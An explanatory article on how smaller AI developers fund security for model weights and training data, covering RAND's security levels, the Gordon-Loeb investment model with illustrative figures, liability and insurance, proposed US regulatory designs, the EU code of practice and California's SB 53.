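# How smaller AI developers invest in protecting model weights and training data

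## Model weights, training data and the firms that hold them

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models hold trained models and training data that outsiders would like to copy. Smaller developers hold the same kinds of assets as the largest laboratories and face many of the same thieves, but they have fewer people and less money, and much of the cost of security does not shrink with the size of the firm. Some people would let each firm set its own security budget. Others would require a minimum standard by law or certification, have firms share services and funding, or have them rent machines that someone else has already secured. The choice depends largely on how security costs scale with firm size and on who bears the loss after a theft.

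### What there is to steal

A model like the one behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers. During training, a program gives the model examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next output closer. After many rounds the program stops, and the final numbers are the model weights. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of California's AI safety statute, defines a model weight similarly, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

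Model weights are stored as files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, cites an estimate that the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, take up terabytes. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without its developer, and the copy works as well as the original. The original files stay in place, so the developer won't notice anything missing.

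Model weights are attractive to thieves because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND reports training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The estimate RAND uses for running such a model was less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word). At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights connect, but might be able to infer it from the weights. With both, the thief can run the model without the developer's usage rules or monitoring.

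An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, so guarding copies of them is pointless. The developer may still have unreleased models and private data to protect.

Training data is the text, images, code, human ratings and other records from which a model learns. Anyone could collect some of it from the web. Developers buy other parts from data brokers or from contractors who write and grade examples to order. RAND chose to study weights rather than data partly because a developer that scrapes public sources or buys from commercial aggregators never has exclusive control of the material.

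The two assets also differ in who needs direct access to them. Hardly anyone needs direct access to the weights. Customers send questions and get answers, and researchers can do most of their work through a software interface that returns results without handing over the file. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a few closely monitored machines. In its press release for the report, RAND (2024) listed this first among the measures that laboratories should take immediately.

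Training data cannot be kept in one place, because people have to read it to label it. A developer training on medical conversations, for example, might buy the records from a supplier and send them to a labelling firm, whose contractors open them on their own computers. The developer then stores the records and the graded answers in a cloud account, and engineers copy them to the machines that clean the data and the machines that train on it. Each step adds a copy, and often another company whose security the developer does not control. RAND's list of ways weights can be stolen includes misconfigured systems, extra copies with weaker protection, and vendors with access to information. Extra copies and outside vendors are a routine part of preparing training data.

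RAND's 2024 report excluded the security of training data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are held in code, documents and people's heads. A researcher can reveal some of this know-how in a short conversation. The 2026 report also excluded raw datasets. RAND therefore has graded security levels for weights and know-how but not for data, so a developer's claim to meet one of these levels implies little about how well it protects its datasets.

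### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND based the 2024 framework largely on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, whose models are among the most capable of their time, and four more had previously worked at such companies. The others came from government, the security industry and the study of insider threats. RAND lists no group from smaller developers, a limitation to consider when applying the levels to those firms.

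The framework lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. An attacker may run unauthorised code on the firm's machines, use stolen credentials, break the access-control system, or bypass it. A separate category covers routes specific to AI, such as distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers. Attackers may also eavesdrop on networks, enter the building, tamper with something the firm buys, or gain inside access through bribes, extortion or a planted job candidate. The attacks range from using a $180 USB cable, which RAND describes as able to give full remote control of a device, to military takeover.

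Attackers can use any of these categories independently to reach the same file. Excellent protection against hacking does not stop someone from bribing an engineer, and RAND stresses that investment in one category does not make up for a gap in another. This is difficult for a small security team, since a firm of forty people faces much of the same list as a firm of four thousand.

RAND sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, for defending against each. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table's figures for people and budgets come from RAND's definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them, and each row lists only one of a level's many measures.

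| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper size of one operation | One measure at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | Staff need a second proof of identity besides a password |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Authorised users reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying harder |
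| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Outside production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

The cap on output at SL4 gives developers with smaller models less protection, because smaller files take less time to steal. If the hardware let out one megabyte per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to leave, giving the firm time to notice. A 140-gigabyte model would take about 39 hours. RAND's experts disagreed about such caps. Some thought them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate use.

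SL3 covers attackers with a hundred times the budget of those SL2 covers, and it also covers insiders. RAND warns that SL2 does not protect against insiders, such as a developer's own staff, although they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. The measures required at higher levels are harder to obtain. SL4 requires confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate the weights even from the machine's operator while the model runs. RAND judged that SL5 was not achievable in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security community.

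RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and intends them to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. A firm may reach the same protection by somewhat different means. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disputed the details of SL3. They disagreed on fundamentals about the top levels. Some held that SL3 already suffices against all attackers, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are therefore rough calibrations, especially the higher ones. The benchmarks also help little with budgeting, because RAND gives dollar figures for the attacker but not for the defender, beyond remarking that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next.

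### What makes a developer small

A smaller developer is a firm that trains or substantially retrains its own models but lacks the revenue and security staff of the largest laboratories. It may still build highly capable models. Lawmakers and analysts measure size in at least three ways, and the results often conflict.

Revenue and staff are the traditional measures of a firm's size. The European Commission's *SME definition* limits small and medium-sized firms to fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. An AI developer that has raised a lot of money but sells little can therefore qualify on turnover even if its balance sheet is far over the limit. A firm that belongs to a larger group may have to count the group's figures too. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap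 enterprises* (2025) adds a category above this one, for firms with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

American states set the threshold much higher. California's SB 53 imposes heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Legislators raised the figure from $100 million in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York then replaced a compute-based test with the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Illinois uses it in a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. A developer with revenue of $300 million would fall below California's threshold but would almost certainly be too big to count as medium-sized under EU rules.

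The second measure is training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and the New York bill uses the same threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models qualify today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most developers are therefore small by this measure, whatever their revenue.

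Capability, meaning what the model can do, is the hardest of the three to measure and probably the most important for security. More compute generally produces a more capable model, but the amount needed for a given capability keeps changing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace held, a result that took 10^26 operations would take an eighth as many two years later, and a developer could achieve it well below the legal threshold. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators express the wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but concede that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

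A developer can be large by one measure and small by another. Google is large by all of them, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is harder to classify. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe its V3 and R1 models as competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks, with an order of magnitude less compute and budget. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, about a fourteenth of the figure for GPT-4. But that sum excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion, so its size by compute depends on whether one counts the final run or the servers. That account does not include DeepSeek's revenue or headcount.

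In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a Paris start-up less than a year old, confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4, according to press accounts. Mistral had little revenue and few staff at the time, but its technical capability was considerable. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Mistral and about Meta, one of the richest companies in the world.

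Revenue and staff indicate how much security a firm can afford. The capability of its model indicates what a thief would gain and how much damage the thief could do with it. Regulators can use compute as a proxy for capability because they can measure it. A firm with low revenue and a highly capable model is in a difficult position, because it has to protect something close to a frontier model on a small firm's budget.

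### Fixed costs, variable costs and external harm

A fixed cost is about the same whatever the firm's size. In security, the salaries of the first few specialists and the fee for an outside audit are mostly fixed. A variable cost grows with staff, machines or data. The hardware login keys that RAND recommends at SL2 are a variable cost, since each employee needs one or two. Many costs are a mixture of the two. For example, a bigger firm's audit takes longer, though usually not in proportion to its size.

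External harm is loss from a breach that falls on people other than the breached firm. A criminal who runs stolen weights without the developer's restrictions may use them against people who have never heard of the developer, and leaked training records can expose the people they describe. RAND considers it reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, for firms to differ widely on what security is adequate when they are mainly responsible for their own economic well-being, but sees a problem when their security has broad consequences for society.

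## The view that each developer should set its own security budget

Developers already have a reason to protect their model weights, because a leak means losing something that was expensive to make. Some people conclude that each developer should decide how much to spend on protection. Few of them have made this argument about model weights specifically. Those who come closest are investors, founders and trade groups who write about regulation or intellectual property, and only some of their reasoning applies to security budgets.

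### The argument from self-interest

In *Protecting Our Edge*, Mohr (2025) told a US House subcommittee hearing on AI and trade secrets in May 2025 that if a firm wants to keep its AI development information proprietary, "that choice must be respected." He spoke for the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents more than 350 companies. He was mainly concerned with Chinese theft, not domestic regulation, but he also listed what a developer might want to keep secret, including training data, model architectures, training methods and records of failed experiments. The firm itself is best placed to know which of these gives it an edge, because an outsider would struggle to tell whether its lead comes from its weights or from a dataset that nobody else has cleaned as well.

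Villasenor (2025), in testimony to a House judiciary subcommittee the same month, said that "no one-size-fits-all policy approach" would suit every sector that uses AI. He was talking about applications, but developers vary too. A firm that trains on patients' records has different things to protect than a firm that trains on public code.

American trade-secret law gives firms a further reason to spend on security. As Mohr explained, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A developer that leaves its weights on an open server may therefore lose the right to sue whoever takes them.

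*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), sets out a similar case without endorsing it. The argument is that market and reputational incentives already push frontier developers to protect their intellectual property, and that many of these firms have the money and expertise to do so without help. The point about money and expertise applies poorly to smaller developers.

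Supporters can also point to the danger of investing too much in security. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the main drawback of security for AI companies is delay, not spending on staff and equipment. When a company restricts access to its weights, fewer employees can contribute to the work, and when it divides up its knowledge, fewer people look at each research problem. He estimates that no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A measure that slowed research by half, or drove researchers to a rival, would be "simply untenable from the company's perspective." Brundage favours shared investment in security, so he is explaining this reasoning, not defending separate budgets.

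Investors make a related complaint about regulation. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to complicated rules while startups can't. He writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has a stake in the issue because it funds AI startups. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) add that compliance diverts a startup's resources from product and business development. Neither piece discusses security budgets, but a security mandate could have the same effect. It could also make a firm spend money on satisfying an auditor instead of on security measures the firm considers more urgent.

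In September 2026, two founders told the newsletter Newcomer how they weigh security spending. Jean-Denis Greze of Town, which makes an AI assistant, said that continuous security monitoring used to cost too much: "Before it wasn't worth it — now it is." Erik Bernhardsson of Modal, an AI infrastructure company, said that his firm uses AI models to partly replace expensive outside security consultants. Neither was talking about protecting model weights. Still, Modal's experience illustrates an advantage of letting firms decide, since a rule requiring outside consultants would have kept it paying for the more expensive method. But Greze's account implies that Town went without continuous monitoring until the price fell.

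### Firms that publish their weights

A rule about guarding weights could be largely irrelevant to a developer that publishes them. In July 2026 many companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions on open models. The letter does not mention security budgets, but its signatories argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*, the first signatories included Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection, all of which already publish weights.

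Firms that release their weights still have secrets. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024, for example, was one the company had not yet officially released. If a firm plans to publish a model next month and a thief takes it today, the firm loses roughly a month's head start. But releasing the weights does not make private training data public. Such a firm might sensibly spend most of its security budget on protecting data and very little on protecting weights, which a rule based only on the capability of its models would not account for.

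### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, put the firm's decision into mathematical form. They considered a firm that already has some security and is deciding how much more to spend on protecting one set of information. The potential loss L is the money the firm would lose in a breach, multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. Spending an amount z lowers that probability from v to S. One of the formulas they studied is

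S = v/(az + 1),

where a measures how much protection each dollar buys. The first dollars help most, and no finite budget brings the risk to zero. The firm gains the reduction in its expected loss and pays z, so it chooses z to maximise

(v − S)L − z.

The developer should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. With this formula, it should spend z = (√(avL) − 1)/a.

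Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is certain to face an attack this year and would lose $20 million if it succeeded. Without extra security, the attack has a 40% chance of success, so the expected loss is $8 million. Let a be 1 per million dollars. The square root of 8 is about 2.83, so the best budget is about $1.83 million, which lowers the chance of a breach to about 14%. The expected loss falls to $2.83 million, and the total cost, including security, is $4.66 million instead of $8 million. Spending another million dollars would reduce the expected loss by only about $740,000, so the developer should stop there, even though it still has about a 14% chance of losing its weights.

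The budget in this example is 23% of the original expected loss, and with this formula it could never exceed 25%. Gordon and Loeb studied a more general version in which the term (az + 1) has an exponent of 1 or more. As the exponent grows, the ceiling rises towards 1/e, or about 37%. They proved that the same ceiling holds for a second family of formulas, S = v^(az+1). Maryland Smith Research (2026), from the university where Gordon and Loeb wrote the paper, still presents 37% as a practical benchmark for executives.

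The 37% figure is a ceiling, so a firm that treats it as a target will usually overspend by the model's own standard. The figure also depends on the formula the model uses for how spending reduces risk. If each dollar of security reduced the expected loss by slightly more than a dollar until the risk was gone, the firm should spend nearly the whole expected loss.

The second family of formulas gives some support to letting each firm set its own budget. Under these formulas, highly vulnerable information can be so expensive to protect that the best extra budget is zero. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, extra spending pays only if the vulnerability is between about 0.1 and 0.7. A developer might reasonably spend nothing more on protecting data that has already passed through several contractors' computers, and put the money toward the weights instead.

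Spending nothing extra on security can also be the right choice when a developer has little to lose. With the invented figures for v and a above, extra spending does not pay if the potential loss is $2.5 million or less. An open-weight developer with few remaining secrets could be in that position.

Gordon and Loeb were clear about their model's limits. It assumes that additional security has no fixed cost, which matters a great deal for a small firm. It also excludes catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets. The model requires estimates of both the value of what is being protected and the probability of a successful attack, and they acknowledged that no simple procedure exists for estimating the probability of an attack or of its success. This difficulty weakens the claim that the firm knows best, because a developer may know what its weights are worth but very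 little about who is trying to steal them.

### Losses that fall on other people

The model includes only the firm's own potential loss. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended it to include harm to others. Suppose that the theft in the example would also cost other people $80 million, another invented figure. Putting the combined loss of $100 million into the same formula gives the best budget for society as a whole, about $5.32 million, which is nearly three times what the firm would choose for itself.

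| Security budget | Chance of breach | Firm's expected loss plus budget | Expected loss to others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $8.00 million | $32.00 million | $40.00 million |
| $1.83 million (best for the firm) | 14% | $4.66 million | $11.31 million | $15.97 million |
| $5.32 million (best for everyone together) | 6% | $6.59 million | $5.06 million | $11.65 million |

Raising or lowering the firm's preferred budget to the socially best level would save other people $6.25 million but leave the firm $1.93 million worse off, so a firm that considers only its own finances will not do it. The firm's better knowledge of its own assets does not solve this, because the two budgets would differ even if it estimated every number perfectly.

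Defenders of private budgets can point out that firms spend heavily on security. *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, a case study of the financial industry, infers from this spending that security must bring a substantial private return. The inference is sound, but it doesn't show how much spending is enough. The firm in the example also spends $1.83 million voluntarily. *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms*, a survey paper that Gordon co-wrote, describes a "strong tendency" for private firms to underinvest. Both works concern businesses outside AI, so they are only rough guides to how AI developers behave.

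Competition may widen the gap. Mitch and colleagues warn that a developer may hold back on security if it believes its rivals are doing the same. They compared four ways of governing AI security and rated self-regulation with voluntary government help lowest on the security achieved, though they considered it among the least burdensome for industry.

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an unusual argument against pushing developers to spend more on security. If thieves could easily take any model, developers would have little reason to invest in a race to build one, so better security might speed up the race. The post concedes that this seems inconsistent with OpenAI raising $40 billion while its security was imperfect. It also sets aside the misuse of stolen models, which is a large part of the external harm at issue here.

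### Liability, customer contracts and insurance

A better reply is to accept that the external harm is real and make the developer pay for it. If a developer had to compensate everyone for the $80 million, its potential loss would rise to $100 million and it would choose the $5.32 million budget without a regulator having to work out the right amount. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a 2024 Bank of Canada paper, reaches a similar result for harm to clients. In its model, firms underinvest because clients cannot observe how much security the firms buy. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum or by shifting the losses from clients to firms.

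Liability for AI developers does not go nearly that far today. In September 2026 US senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass and could not determine what would count as "reasonable". The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Those duties are separate from compensating victims, and smaller developers fall below the revenue threshold for the heavier ones anyway. Someone harmed by a criminal with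 stolen weights would probably have to rely on general negligence law, and would have to link the developer's poor security to another person's crime.

Even strict liability would work badly against a small firm. If the developer in the example has only $30 million to lose, a $100 million claim cannot cost it more than that. The security budget that is best for the firm is then about $2.46 million, less than half the amount that would be best for society.

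This reply also requires developers to carry more liability for breaches, which is in some tension with what the industry has asked for. Perault wants the law to hold people responsible when they use AI to cause harm, but if a thief who uses stolen weights is abroad or can't be identified, nobody is held responsible. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed liability protections for companies that voluntarily submit models for federal review, including relief from state rules on frontier model security (Insurance Journal, 2025).

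Customer contracts can shift some of the loss to the developer. A business that sends confidential documents to a developer can demand compensation if they leak, or ask for evidence of good security before it signs. If customers bore $10 million of the external harm in the example and their contracts passed all of it back to the developer, its best budget would again be about $2.46 million. The other $70 million would fall on people who have no contract with the developer. Contracts probably help protect training data more than weights, because the supplier of a dataset knows who holds it and can set terms before handing it over. The people described in the records usually can't set terms. Most of these agreements are private, so there is little public evidence about how much liability smaller developers accept.

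Insurers could encourage security through their prices. Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017), in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, quote the US Department of Homeland Security's hope that insurers would offer more coverage to firms that take preventive measures and base premiums on how well each firm protects itself. This requires insurers that can judge a developer's security. If the premium is the same however secure the firm is, insurance weakens its incentive to invest in security. For example, if a policy covers $15 million of a firm's own $20 million loss at a flat price, the firm's best security budget falls from $1.83 million to about $410,000, and the chance of a breach doubles to 28%. Insurance also doesn't make a firm account for harm to others unless the firm was already liable for it. Public figures on the premiums and exclusions that smaller AI developers face are scarce,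 so insurers' current influence on them is unclear.

Most of these incentives depend on someone finding out about the breach. Brundage notes that a company might get hacked without the public ever learning of it. The hack could then harm users and national security without consequences for the company.

A stronger incentive also has little effect on a firm that cannot afford to act on it. A developer with $2 million to spare will not spend $5.32 million on security, however large its liability. Mohr, who wanted firms' choices respected, told the same hearing that smaller AI startups lack the resources to detect and defend against state-sponsored attacks, and asked Congress to expand the help available to them.

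## The view that security should be required by law or certification

The developer in the Gordon-Loeb example spends far less on security than would be best for society, and liability, contracts and insurance can close only part of that gap. Supporters of mandatory security would close it through laws or certification that set a minimum level of security for every comparable developer.

### Why firms might want a rule they would not follow alone

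Mitch and colleagues warn that laboratories racing to build more capable systems may treat security as something that slows them down. They cite former employees of frontier laboratories who described a lax approach to safety and security and blamed it on the desire to move fast. Several laboratories have published security policies, but these policies are not legally binding, draw on different technical standards, and set different thresholds for adding protection.

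Competition can produce this result even when security is worth buying, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a security measure costs each of two rival developers $3 million and cuts its own expected loss from theft by $5 million. The measure also delays new releases, so a firm that adopts it alone loses $10 million of business to the other and ends up $8 million worse off. If both adopt it, neither falls behind and each is $2 million better off, but either could then gain more by dropping the measure and taking $10 million of business from its rival. So neither firm adopts it. A rule that binds both would make each $2 million better off, before counting any benefit to outsiders.

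The argument depends on the rule covering every important rival. If a foreign developer isn't covered and takes $10 million of business from each of the two firms, each firm is back to losing $8 million. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that Chinese competitors may not face similarly strict standards. A government might still consider the rule worthwhile because it prevents harm to other people, but the firms would no longer have a reason to support it.

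Supporters also argue that a small developer with a dangerous model should not be exempt, because a stolen model is just as harmful when its developer has little revenue. An exemption could even make small firms more attractive targets, since a thief who wants a capable model will probably look for the worst-protected one.

### RAND's three designs

Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in other American industries, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and sketched three hypothetical schemes for AI developers. The thresholds and fines in these schemes are illustrative.

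The strictest proposal, SAFE-AI (Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI), would need an act of Congress. It would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the US Department of Commerce that evaluates models with developers' consent, into a regulator with legal powers. The department would write the regulations. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would set the training-compute thresholds that sort developers into tiers.

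| Tier | Operations used in training | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10^26 | A plan to meet baseline controls and defend against states; regular audits, government penetration tests and continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^26 | A plan to meet baseline controls; a yearly audit |
| 3 | Less than 10^23 | Registration of models; baseline controls, with the developer certifying its own compliance |

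The baseline controls would be prescriptive: the regulator would specify both the measure and how to carry it out. They could correspond roughly to SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. For the hardest problems, the regulator would specify only a result, such as preventing state hackers from copying the weights, and let the developer choose the method. These targets would correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4. The sketch sets no lower limit for the bottom tier, so taken literally, it would apply the baseline to even very small developers.

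To check compliance, the regulator would inspect buildings, interview staff and compare each developer's written plan with what it actually does. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours and summarize lesser ones every quarter. Specialists from the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could attack some developers' systems to look for weaknesses. Employees could report violations confidentially.

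A developer that failed an audit would first get a deadline for repairs, for example 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, it could face a fine:

- $100,000 to $500,000 for a moderate violation, such as reporting an incident late
- $500,000 to $10 million for repeatedly failing to put core controls in place
- $10 million or more for systemic failure or wilful negligence, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the developer fixed the problem

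Total fines would be capped at a fixed share of annual revenue, for example 2%. The regulator could also name the developer publicly or halt its training runs.

SecureAI Authorization would use the government's purchasing power instead of a new law. The White House budget office would issue the policy, and federal purchasing rules would make authorization a condition of selling AI systems to agencies. The office that runs FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, would write requirements based on the data a model handles. A model that handles personnel files would need protection equivalent to SL1 to SL3, one that handles law enforcement data would need SL4, and one that handles Secret or Top Secret material would need SL5. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024, so there might be no qualified developer at first.

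Under SecureAI, a developer would hire an accredited outside assessor, submit a security plan and receive an authorization lasting perhaps two years. It would have to scan its systems regularly, report incidents and be reassessed after major changes to a model. A developer that neglected these duties could have its authorization suspended or revoked, which would be a serious threat to a company with large federal contracts but not to a start-up that sells only to private customers.

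In the third design, an industry consortium called the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO) would write the standards. Its committees would include leading developers, security experts and non-voting government observers. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept audits and the consortium's decisions. An independent auditor would check each developer, and the consortium would list certified models in a public register. It could withdraw a certificate and publish the reasons, but could not fine anyone. Mitch and colleagues note that industry-run schemes in other sectors have still relied on government-backed powers, which the AI industry lacks. The consortium also poses a risk for smaller developers, because the leading firms on its committees could write standards that suit their own systems.

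RAND rated each design on the security it would achieve, how likely developers would be to comply, and how well it would limit burdens. The table reverses the burden rating, so "high" means a heavy burden.

| Design | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | High |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
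| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are informed but approximate judgements. For example, RAND's more detailed comparison lists the burden of industry certification as "moderate" instead of low. Certification could also do better than its rating if developers know which measures are cheap and effective. Difficult controls do not always improve security, and a government scheme could encourage firms to do the minimum needed to pass. But a consortium that needs firms to join voluntarily has an obvious reason to keep its requirements easy.

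### The standards a rule would use

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and the standards for protecting model weights are incomplete. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's security levels SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance, including SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found no detailed standard for several measures, including limits on how fast data can leave a system, monitoring of how people and programs interact with the weights, and confidential computing.

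They want NIST to fill these gaps through its usual process of public drafts and comments. That process is slow compared with AI development, so NIST has started a pilot called "Zero Drafts" to release early versions sooner. With a faster process, NIST might write a practice into a standard before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and industry leaders what the field most needed. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies came seventh on the list of most important priorities, which implies that the experts did not yet consider existing protocols adequate. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits and could profit from the recommendation. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

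Britain relies on voluntary guidance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) writes a code when it thinks industry is not dealing adequately with a significant risk, and it recommends that organisations treat the relevant codes as a minimum, according to its page *Cyber security codes of practice*. *UK Software Security AI Codes of Practice* (2025), from ISC2, an association of security professionals, sets out the 13 principles of the code for AI. They include tracking and protecting assets, securing the supply chain, and disposing of data and models properly. The code applies to data custodians as well as developers, which makes it more useful than RAND's levels for a firm worried about its training data, although an engineer can't work out from a principle such as "protect assets" what to install.

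People also disagree about how specific the rules should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with detailed rules. Detailed rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and adding rules as regulators learn more. It accepts that some requirements could already be written as rules.

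The case for regulating frontier developers through broad principles assumes that they can handle regulatory uncertainty. This is plausible for a company with a large legal department, but much less so for a firm of forty people. A small firm might prefer a list of twenty required controls, even a slightly outdated one, to a principle that it has to pay a consultant to interpret. The type of rule that works best for frontier developers may therefore work poorly for smaller ones.

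### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced models on the market. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's security chapter part of the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

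Developers who don't follow the optional code must still meet the duties in the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show by other means that they comply. The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. From August 2, 2026, according to the same overview, the Commission can enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

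The code's full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is much more specific about weights than any of the American state laws. A developer that signs the code sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, which resembles RAND's SL3. The developer must consider whether its model's capabilities call for protection against others as well. For weights it has not released, it then has to:

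- keep a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory for legitimate use
- review at least every six months which people and programs have access
- run background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access
- use confidential computing "as appropriate"

The developer may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. The chapter's only measure specific to training data is a check for signs of tampering, which protects the model from sabotage but does not stop a thief from copying the dataset.

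The requirements are lighter for smaller firms mainly in paperwork and management. Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may submit less detailed reports about their models. They may make one board member responsible for overseeing risk, where a bigger company would need a committee, and may ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluations. They must still take the same security measures, including the register, the encryption and the background checks.

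A different provision may help small firms much more. It exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one. Many smaller developers could qualify, since their models often trail the best open-weight ones. But the exemption is hard to apply to a specialised model that is weaker than a free one in general and stronger at, for example, designing proteins.

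The experts who led the drafting of the chapter think the compute threshold covers too many firms. They wrote the chapter assuming that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They want the Commission to raise the threshold, use measures of capability, or give developers a fast way to contest the presumption.

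### What the American states require

California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), requires large frontier developers to disclose their security practices but leaves the level of security to them. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), each must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from outsiders and its own staff. It must also explain how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, a requirement the California Governor's Office (2025) highlighted when the governor signed the bill. The law doesn't specify a standard or set a minimum, so a developer with weak security would comply if it described that security truthfully and did what it described.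 Developers may redact details that would help an attacker.

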